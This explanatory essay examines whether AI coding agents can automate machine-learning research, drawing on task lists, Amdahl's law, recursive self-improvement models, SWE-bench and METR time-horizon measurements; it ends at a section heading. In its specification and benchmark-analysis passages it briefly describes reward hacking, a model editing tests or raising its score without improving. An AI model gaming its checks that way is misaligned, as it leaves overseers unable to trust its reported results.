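# Can AI coding systems automate machine-learning research?

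## How a machine-learning system is built, and where code-writing enters

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers that a training program has adjusted until the model predicts text well. People need ordinary code to gather the data, adjust the numbers, keep the computers running and test the resulting model. At some companies, language models now write most of that code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

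AI research and development (AI R&D) covers all the work of producing a better AI model, from choosing ideas to training and testing. Code is one of the things this work requires, and possibly not the scarce one. A good deal of the work is reading, arguing, or waiting for a machine to finish. To judge how much of AI R&D a code-writing system could take over, we need a list of the tasks involved.

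### A list of the tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks, and their standard tool is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations. It is too coarse for AI research. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho noted in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, that the first task listed for the closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which would cover almost anything an AI engineer does.

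To remedy this, they drew on earlier studies and brainstorming to make a more detailed list for this one occupation, with more than sixty tasks that people do at the leading AI companies. The tasks fall into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. They split a task when AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They divided decisions that call for taste, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe, especially finely, because people disagree about those. They considered sorting the work by stages of training but didn't, because a task like writing experiment code would appear in several stages.

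Each task also has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of a task that a human mostly drives, and at 3 it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are estimates that the three authors call quite subjective, and Epoch AI published the piece in a newsletter that doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views. The list is therefore better evidence of what the work involves than of how much of it AI can do. It also describes how humans work now, and the authors acknowledge that it would miss any progress AI systems made by a quite different route.

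Interviews with practitioners give the categories some support. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and sorted the answers into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communication, and studying other people's work. These overlap heavily with Epoch's six. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also used Epoch's categories in *Research acceleration* (2026) to sort what its researchers' coding agents do, which suggests that the categories fit the work of at least one large laboratory fairly well.

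### One improvement, from idea to release

Take an invented case. A laboratory's language model repairs a software bug well when the fault sits in one file, and badly when it runs through several. Somebody has to decide whether this weakness deserves people and computing time ahead of a dozen others. (High-level planning of this sort is still a minimal fraction of what coding agents write at OpenAI.)

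The team must also decide where in training to intervene. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The program repeats this across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training covers the later stages that make this predictor useful. The model imitates worked examples, or people rate its answers, or it attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed, which is called reinforcement learning. More code in the pre-training data might help with multi-file bugs, and so might reinforcement learning on such bugs. This team chooses reinforcement learning because it usually costs less to try.

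To turn that idea into a design, the team needs a specification, which is a statement of what it wants that is exact enough to tell success from failure. A machine can check "the test that exposed the bug now passes, and every test that passed before still passes," but "fix the bug properly" is too vague. Even the exact version could be satisfied by a model that writes code nobody can read or edits the tests. Someone has to think of each omission that matters and add a clause to cover it, preferably before training starts.

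Next, the team builds the datasets and code. It gathers real bug reports from public projects, along with the programmers' fixes. It then removes bugs whose tests pass or fail at random, reports that reveal the answer, and anything that overlaps with the problems it will later use for testing. The team uses the remaining bugs to write a training environment, which is a set of tasks with an automatic scorer. For each task, the environment opens a fresh copy of the project, lets the model edit it, runs the tests and returns a score. The team also has to change the training program to use those scores.

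Code-writing is most clearly involved here, and the people Owen interviewed expected this work to be automated first. Even then, the outlook for data work was mixed. Owen listed creating a dataset, along with writing code, among the tasks that looked easier to automate, but considered the prospects for improving an existing dataset unclear.

The team then trains a small model, followed by a larger one if the small run looks promising. Epoch AI's description of this phase also includes monitoring the runs and fixing them when something goes wrong, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping the finished model stable for its users. Much of the phase is waiting, which sets machine learning apart from most programming. A web developer can often rebuild a site in minutes to see whether a change worked. Rebuilding a whole model can cost millions of dollars and take months, according to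 an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners. Even revising a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message) and testing it systematically might take days or weeks. Using an agent to write code faster does little to shorten these waits.

When the run ends, the team compares the new model with the old one on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For bug repair the best-known is SWE-bench. As Anthropic describes it, the model receives an actual open-source codebase and a real bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the fault and passes the project's own tests. (Leading models have come so close to its ceiling that a real team would want something harder.)

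Suppose the score rises by four points. The model may have learned to trace faults across files, but the gain could also be chance, or some test problems could have slipped into the training data. Or the model could have raised its score in a way the team didn't intend, without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to read the model's attempts and work out what experiment to run next. Owen's interviewees thought this, like high-level planning, was hard to automate because it takes deep reasoning in unfamiliar situations and leaves little room for error.

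The team then has to report what it found and argue for including the change in the core training run, alongside everyone else's improvements. The change may still be dropped, since changes that help separately can interfere with one another. If it is included, the laboratory trains the full model and tests it, for dangerous behaviour among other things, and people decide whether to release it. Automation might make some of this phase unnecessary. Epoch AI gives the example of the memo that summarises key takeaways, which AI systems may not need if they have other ways to pass results to each other.

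OpenAI observes that a failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process. A slow step can also hold it up. If writing code takes a fifth of the elapsed time, then making it instant saves at most a fifth, a limit that computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

### What a coding agent does

In 2021 the leading code-writing tools were a form of autocomplete. GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's Codex model, took the text around the programmer's cursor and proposed the next line or the rest of a function. In the comments on Michaël Trazzi's *The Codex Skeptic FAQ* (2021), a LessWrong post, one user described starting a line with "return" or "x =" and waiting for the tool to finish it. Another needed a function to find where two lines cross, which they would normally have copied from a website. Copilot wrote it, and the user then wrote tests and ran them. The human noticed what code was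 needed, judged the suggestion, ran the program and decided what to do next.

Chatbots changed this only partly. People at Anthropic used the early ones to generate short snippets of code, which they copied into their editors by hand.

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs, read the output and continue until it judges a task done. The model itself still only produces text. A fairly simple program around the model makes the difference, and it works in a loop:

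1. The program sends the model the task, a description of the available tools (read a file, change a file, run a command) and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes a reply, which either requests a tool or announces that the work is finished.
3. If the reply requests a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the record. This might be the contents of a file, an error message or a list of failed tests.
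4. The program goes back to the start, until the model announces that it has finished or the budget runs out.

One of Anthropic's tests shows this loop clearly. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again. Copilot in 2021 could have suggested a line that looked faster, but the programmer would have had to time the code to find out whether it was.

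All of this depends on the feedback from step 3. A timer gives a clear result after every attempt, but testing whether a dataset is good may take a month of training or give no answer at all. An agent's statement that it has finished is not strong evidence that the work is correct. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, an account of OpenAI's internal figures for autumn 2026, assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

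### The argument over Codex in 2021

People were debating whether coding tools would speed up AI development well before agents of this kind existed. Trazzi wrote his FAQ in response to programmer friends who didn't expect code models to affect their day jobs. One claim he disputed was that language models trained on code bring the full automation of programming no closer. He argued that the models already made the engineers who build them slightly more productive, for instance when they used an unfamiliar API (the set of commands through which one program uses another). Those engineers would then build a better code model, which would help them even more. Some programmers complained that the tools didn't help with hard thinking. He replied that the tools sped up writing the connecting code that fills large projects, and that hard thinking itself involves many rounds of trying things out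 in code.

A commenter asked how much of this was "quality of code" and how much "quality of data". The commenter guessed that any gains OpenAI's engineers got from using Copilot would matter little compared with adding a company's codebase to the training data, and that training Copilot on its own output would not help it much. Trazzi agreed that generated code would add nothing to the training set and that Copilot did not directly help anyone get good data or better algorithms, but he kept two smaller claims. The first was that developers show which solutions they prefer when they accept suggestions, and a company can train on that. The second was that most development work consists of repeated cycles of cleaning data, running trainings and changing the architecture (the internal layout of the model), which the tools would make "a tiny bit faster".

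This description of the work is still accurate, and OpenAI's account of its own process five years later involves much the same cycle. It was a weak argument for acceleration, though. Trazzi was right that companies collect and clean data with code, and Copilot could help write the cleaning script. But Copilot could not determine which documents to discard, and it did not shorten the training run. How much the loop matters depends on what share of each cycle goes to writing code, and nobody in the discussion had a measurement of that. Agents have since changed the situation somewhat, because an agent that can launch a run and read the results can help with parts of the cycle that autocomplete could not.

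Another commenter objected to the form of the argument. This commenter took the claim that language models bring full automation no closer to mean that no upgrade would ever turn a language model into a complete programmer, and thought a productivity gain does not refute that. Better nootropics (drugs meant to sharpen thinking) might also make programmers faster, but it would be odd to call them a step towards automating programming. Trazzi replied that nobody knew whether scaling up language models would be enough, and asked the commenter to imagine a nootropic that is free to tens of millions of users and whose maker collects data from its use to improve it. The commenter granted that such a thing could be evidence for both conclusions, but still distinguished between them. Enormous productivity gains from Codex would suggest that full automation was coming soon, mostly because they would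 show how far such a model can improve, and only in small part because OpenAI's programmers would be working faster.

The commenter had the stronger argument. A laboratory could double its pace while people still chose every experiment, which would be a large acceleration but far from full automation. Trazzi's loop requires only acceleration, so it has little bearing on his friends' claim, which was about automation.

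Others in the discussion distrusted the code itself. One cited a study in which 40% of Copilot's contributions in high-risk scenarios were vulnerable to attack, and another found it hard to imagine generated code being useful in software that people have to maintain. Trazzi thought silly mistakes were trivial to fix, but that is only true of mistakes somebody notices.

Noticing what needs to be done is easier for some work than for other work, and much depends on how the request is framed. Anthropic describes how its staff take on more open-ended requests as they gain experience. A new employee is told that the export button is broken, while a more experienced one is told that the network slows down under heavy load and has to find out why. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can already match or outperform skilled humans at executing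 a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps persist when it has to choose the goal.

Benchmarks mostly measure well-specified tasks, because an automatic scorer needs a definite success condition. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this biases them away from the messiness of real work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark results may not reflect automation in practice. Whether a task involves writing code doesn't reliably show whether agents can do it, either. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves finished models to users. For each stage, from cleaning a dataset to picking the next problem, the question is whether anyone can specify the work exactly enough, and check the result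 reliably enough, for an agent to do it.

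## How faster programming could speed up AI research

The argument for acceleration is that coding tools save researchers time, researchers use that time to run more experiments, the experiments lead to better models, and better models make better coding tools. Each of these steps could fail even if the one before it succeeds.

A coding tool saves time only if it takes more hours off typing and debugging than people spend describing the task, reading the result and repairing it. The saved time leads to more experiments only if coding was limiting the number of experiments. For example, a team that wants its model to repair bugs spanning several files gains nothing by finishing the training environment a week early if every computer in the laboratory is busy for the next month. Anthropic describes a similar shortage. Employees who work with its strongest models now come up with far more ideas,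 tools and simulations than the company has the capacity to pursue.

The extra experiments also have to be worth running. A team that can run only ten trials a month presumably picks the ten most promising, so it will probably learn less from the next ten. Improvements found in small models then have to work in large ones, and the resulting model has to be better at research in particular. A model that has mostly gained legal knowledge may be more useful to lawyers but no more useful to the laboratory's own programmers.

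Losses multiply along the chain. If half of each proportional gain carried over to the next link (an invented figure), a 10% rise in coding speed would give 5% more experiments, models that improve by an extra 2.5%, and tools that are 1.25% better. The loop also has a delay, because a laboratory has to train and test a model before anyone can use it to build the next one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay as one of three quantities that govern the loop, along with the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of further progress.

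### Amdahl's law

The early links of the chain have a simple piece of arithmetic behind them. Suppose a project takes time $T$. A tool speeds up a share $f$ of the work and does that share $s$ times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so the new total is

$$T_{\text{new}} = (1-f)\,T + \frac{f\,T}{s}.$$

The speed-up $S$ is the old time divided by the new time. $T$ cancels, which leaves Amdahl's law:

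$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

The textbook *Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (2025) derives it the same way for a computer in which one component, such as the processor, gets faster.

If coding takes 30% of a project's time and a tool makes coding ten times as fast, the project takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of its original time, so it goes 1.37 times as fast. Making coding instant would raise the speed-up only to 1/0.7, or 1.43 times as fast. If the tool instead speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time and goes 5.3 times as fast.

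| Share of work accelerated | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

The share of the work a tool speeds up usually matters more than how much faster it makes that work. For example, doubling the speed of 90% of the work saves more time than making 30% of it instant.

### How much of the work is engineering

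In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen summarizes his 2024 interviews with eight researchers, which give an early idea of how large $f$ might be. Planning and forming hypotheses seemed to take fairly little of the participants' time. Coding and debugging took much more, even for senior people who managed teams. All eight expected engineering to be the main part of AI R&D that AI would automate over the following five years, and two also named generating or curating data as promising.

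The participants disagreed about how much AI would help with their work. Two expected agents that would implement experiments from a description in ordinary language. Based on how these two said they spent their time, such agents might take over half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and four fell in between. One participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. By Amdahl's law, a researcher would gain that much if between a sixth and a third of their work became instant.

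Owen also showed them sample test problems and asked what would follow if AI could solve them unaided. One problem was to replace a language model's attention mechanism (the part that relates each word to the others) with one that needs less computation, then retrain the model and measure the result. Another was to find a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight thought an AI that could solve such problems would automate a substantial fraction of their working hours. One, who had spent at least a month on variants of that attention mechanism, estimated 60% of their time, which would make their work at most 2.5 times as fast. Another thought such an AI would save hours or days in a project of several months.

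Six participants also doubted that AI would reach that point soon. If Anthropic's claims about Claude's performance on well-specified experiments are right, those six were too cautious about the technology. We still wouldn't know whose estimates of working hours were right. Participants estimated from memory how they divided their working time, and some of that work happens during training runs. If a researcher writes the next experiment while the current one trains, faster coding may not produce either result sooner.

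### Where the formula is too simple

Amdahl's law depends on a fixed division between the work that speeds up and the work that doesn't, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out for computers. In research, that division changes. A tool that makes coding ten times faster in the 30% example reduces it to only 4% of the shorter project, so speeding up coding further would save almost no time. But tools also spread to new tasks, as they did when agents took over from autocomplete. If $f$ rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the ceiling on the overall speedup rises from 1.43 to 10. The ceiling therefore applies to a particular tool, and later tools that speed up more of the work could exceed it.

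People may also do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. Suppose a researcher codes for three hours of a ten-hour day and gets a tool that makes coding ten times faster. They could finish the same work in 7.3 hours. Or they could keep coding for three hours and produce what used to take thirty, so the day's output would have taken 37 hours before, which is a 3.7-fold increase. Computer engineers call this way of counting Gustafson's law. It overstates the tool's benefit because it values the thirtieth hour of code as highly as the first. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) accepts Gustafson's point for routine problems, but argues that adding agents doesn't help with novel ones, where one person's thinking is the constraint. Machine-learning research includes both kinds of problem, since running the same experiment at twenty settings is routine but interpreting the results may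 not be.

Some of the extra work that AI coding systems do would not have been worth paying an engineer for. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company had left the errors alone, presumably because it had better uses for an engineer's time, so the fixes are a real gain but worth less than four years of that time. Similarly, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

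Finally, Amdahl's law assumes that the faster work is as good as the slower work. If it is worse, somebody has to check it. Suppose checking adds a tenth of the original project time in the 30% example. The total rises from 0.73 to 0.83 and the speed-up falls from 1.37 to 1.20, which removes nearly half of the gain. Anthropic says that human code review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and it has since started using Claude to review code too. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Quality can therefore improve as well, and Amdahl's law does not count the benefit of an experiment that takes as long as before but gives a clearer answer.

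### The objection to Codex

Gwern Branwen, the pseudonymous writer behind Gwern.net, applied Amdahl's law to Codex in a 2021 LessWrong comment. Gwern argued that software engineers at a company like Google spend little time writing small self-contained scripts, which Codex did well, and much more time maintaining large systems and reviewing other people's changes. Code that is 99% accurate may be nowhere near good enough for that work. If a person still has to check everything and step in, the gain can only be modest, just as learning to type very fast doesn't transform anyone's career. Gwern confidently predicted that Codex would not make programmers even ten times as productive.

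Gwern's example is a small feature on his own site, a pop-up that shows a summary of a Wikipedia article. It went through eight implementations, and the last was very similar to the first. Most of the time went into finding out what the feature should do, and little into coding it.

Gwern suggested in the same comment that a code model close to useless for maintenance might still bring enormous gains in AI research, by ranking possible changes to a learning algorithm and testing the plausible ones. The code at the heart of a deep-learning system can be a few hundred lines long, and some major advances changed very few of them. Adding "shortcut" connections, which made it practical to train much deeper networks, took one to three lines. This is a good reason not to apply estimates from ordinary programming to machine learning. But most of the time and computing needed for a one-line change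 goes into the training run that shows whether it works, so the argument holds only if a feasible number of runs is enough to find useful changes.

Since then, maintenance work has become much less of an obstacle. Three years later, a reader replying to Gwern could often get a working fix at once by pasting a bug report into an AI code editor, if the reader had guessed the right file. In a more recent case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computers, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days. Gwern's estimate of Codex was sound, but the share of programming that a tool can speed up has grown a great deal. The point about human review has held up better, as Anthropic's own bottleneck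 shows, although it applies less the more people trust automated review.

### When a speed-up sustains itself

A laboratory that adopts a tool that speeds up its work by a factor of 1.37 stays at that faster pace, but the pace doesn't keep rising. For it to keep rising without more people or computers, each round of improvement has to make the next round easier by more than using up easy ideas makes it harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that laboratories have already made and can't make again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

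Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) express this mathematically in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. "Recursive self-improvement" usually means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, but because its definitions vary so much, the paper's focus is instead on when there is a "self-sustaining acceleration". Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory learns to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Progress here means proportional growth in $A$, so once $A$ has doubled, the laboratory must make improvements twice as large to keep $A$ growing at the same rate.

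Three elasticities decide whether it can. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

- $p$ is the change in the rate of new improvements when $A$ rises by 1% and the researchers and their AI tools stay the same.
- $q$ is the change in the rate of new improvements when AI capability rises by 1%.
- $r$ is the change in AI capability when $A$ rises by 1%.

The effect of better AI tools is the product $qr$, because it passes through both links. Growth accelerates by itself if $p + qr > 1$, or equivalently if

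$$qr > 1 - p.$$

The left side is the loop's contribution, and the right side is the shortfall caused by ideas getting harder to find. If $p$ is 0.4, AI tools have to contribute more than 0.6 for growth to speed up, so a contribution of 0.7 would be enough. At 0.5, research would be faster than it would have been without the tools, but growth would still slow down over time. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found $p$ to be well below 1, and such industries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing steadily.

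This condition does not include full automation. A laboratory could automate all its research and still slow down if ideas got harder to find quickly enough. This weakens Anthropic's argument that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research judgement. The company says people would concentrate on setting the direction, which it puts at less than a tenth of the work, and leave the rest to Claude. If setting the direction takes 5% of the original time, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at 20 times. That would be an enormous but one-off gain. For it to compound, the returns would have to keep ahead of the growing difficulty of finding ideas, or the 5% would have to keep shrinking.

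### Estimates of the loop's strength

To test the condition, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They check whether the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to 1. The second is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency is multiplied by about 2.7, which they estimate as 6.5 from the historical relation between computing power and scores. The third is the increase in research productivity from one more point, which must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, to meet the condition.

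Under this model of AI progress, Anthropic's acceleration would be self-sustaining if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made its research 15% more productive. Nobody has measured that directly. The paper instead uses a longer comparison, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the evidence for any gain in engineering was inconclusive, to Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have since reported roughly a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have compounded to more than ninefold. The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

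The 9% figure may be too high, because the fourfold gain is self-reported, very likely an overestimate according to the paper, and covers only people's work, which is one of several inputs to research. But 9% is also an average over a period in which the tools improved a lot, so the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate of algorithmic progress listed in the paper is tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, in which case the loop would already be strong enough. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That level of confidence seems right, as the paper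 is better evidence about what to measure than about whether the laboratories have passed the threshold.

An acceleration could also be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI reduces the computation needed for only one of them. As that computation approaches zero, the other process accounts for almost all of the total, and further help with the first makes almost no difference. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computation instead of time. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, similarly expect an agent to find the easy improvements, like a robot that helps pick apples by taking the ones within easy reach. The spurt may also be narrow,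 because AI could get much better at the checkable tasks that improve algorithms without getting much better at the other things people want from it.

Tadepalli reaches a more balanced conclusion with a model that separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. These correspond roughly to $f$ and $s$ in Amdahl's law. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, while improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks. Both must therefore improve fast enough, because the slower one limits the overall rate of progress.

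In this model, people always keep some tasks, but their share keeps shrinking, so the maximum speed-up keeps rising. The maximum is also higher than under Amdahl's law, because extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another. With 90% of tasks automated and unlimited computing power for running AI researchers, Amdahl's law allows a tenfold speed-up, while the value Tadepalli uses for this flexibility allows more than 300-fold. The result therefore depends heavily on a value that nobody knows well, and how far research labour can substitute for computing power is disputed.

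For the loop to sustain itself, each kind of progress needs a return above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges extend well below 1, and the loop sustains itself in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which could stop an acceleration that the model allows. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined, and published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold.

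Both calculations predate METR's review of Anthropic's internal data, which found the company's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A self-sustaining acceleration would be expected to roughly double the pace early on, but a large one-off gain would look the same for the first year.

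## Writing code: from benchmark scores to finished software

To apply Amdahl's law to programming, we need to know which parts of it AI can do and how much time that saves. We can't learn either from the share of code that AI writes. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions in the US, based on a classifier trained to recognise AI-generated functions and run on more than 30 million changes by 170,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. But that figure doesn't include the time people spent checking those functions. Tests of agents working alone and records of what developers finish with and without AI are better evidence. AI looks considerably more impressive in the tests than in the records.

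### How SWE-bench scores a fix

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) turns 2,294 bugs that people have already fixed in 12 popular Python projects into test problems. Each problem starts from a pull request, a set of changes that a programmer proposes and others review before merging it into the project. Jimenez and colleagues chose pull requests that fixed a reported issue and came with tests, then restored the project to its state just before the fix.

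The model has to repair the rewound project from the bug report alone, without seeing the tests that came with the human fix. The scoring program then runs those tests on the edited project. The model gets credit only if every test that failed because of the bug now passes and every test that passed before still passes.

Suppose a date library adds one month to 31 January and returns 3 March. The hidden test checks that the library now returns 28 February. Any edit that produces this answer without breaking something else counts as a fix, so an ugly two-hundred-line fix gets the same score as a clean two-line one.

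In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. It had to write each fix in one go, from files that a search program had picked. The following spring, researchers at Princeton put GPT-4 in a loop where it could open files and run commands, and its score rose from under 2% to about 12%. So some of the early progress came from the program around the model.

The problems themselves had faults. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists overly specific tests, vague descriptions and software that was hard to set up. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that wasn't in the bug report. OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to produce a cleaner set, SWE-bench Verified. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of that set in October 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% in November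 2025. Newer models have come close to the maximum score, and OpenAI has found that many of the problems they still failed had faulty tests, so the benchmark is no longer a good measure of further progress.

The rise from 2% to near-perfect scores in about three years reflects a real improvement in what models can do. But in every one of these problems, somebody had already noticed the bug, written it up and decided it was worth fixing. The project already had working tests, and nobody had to review the model's code or maintain it afterwards. A near-perfect score therefore shows that agents can make single, well-specified fixes, which are only part of a programmer's job.

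### How METR measures a time horizon

To test whether a model can do more than a single fix, METR measures its time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model runs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses human time because it strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. Agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

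METR's procedure has four steps:

1. Collect tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score, from very short ones to ones that take many hours.
2. Have people with suitable expertise do the tasks, and record their times. For some long tasks, METR estimates the time instead.
3. Run the model on every task several times and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each human time.

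The curve is logistic, which means that it falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones in an S-shape. If $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

For a task with $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the odds of success by the same factor. With a made-up steepness of 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of 12-hour tasks, 35% of 24-hour tasks and 65% of 6-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 2.4 hours, roughly 2.3 halvings below 12 hours. The 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% horizon for anyone who wants to hand over a task and not think about it again.

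### The latest values, and how far to trust them

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

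Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, though. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved most of the tasks, so few hard ones were left to show where its success rate fell to half, and METR had guessed the human times for many of those. METR (2026) explains in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis also matter more. A mistake in regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, had inflated the figures. When METR (2026) corrected it in March, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' figures changed less.

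A doubling of the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth while horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes may have required little improvement in ability. This doesn't explain the more recent growth, because Fithian found that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with task length almost as METR assumed.

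METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand and doesn't give a success rate (presumably 50%). If it is right, the year's progress ended near the top of Cotra's range, whose 80th percentile was 40 hours.

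The models did much worse on the more open-ended work in the update. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can practise on problems whose answers a program can check, so it isn't surprising that they improve fastest on those. We therefore can't assume that a week-long horizon on checkable tasks extends to other kinds of work.

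Even for ordinary programming, a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model can do a programmer's eight-hour day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are closer to those of a new hire or an outside contractor than to those of someone who knows the project. The tasks are also much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks.

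Naam calculates that on real work inside AI companies, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Benchmark scores would suggest horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on the times of generally skilled programmers, and an expert may be up to ten times as fast. A ten-hour task on METR's scale could therefore be an hour's work for the person who would actually do it. If we take out the full factor of ten, agents still reach only a third or a quarter of the expected length. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark horizons are projected from a general capabilities index and not measured on the same models, but its direction agrees with METR's own warnings.

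### METR's trials with experienced developers

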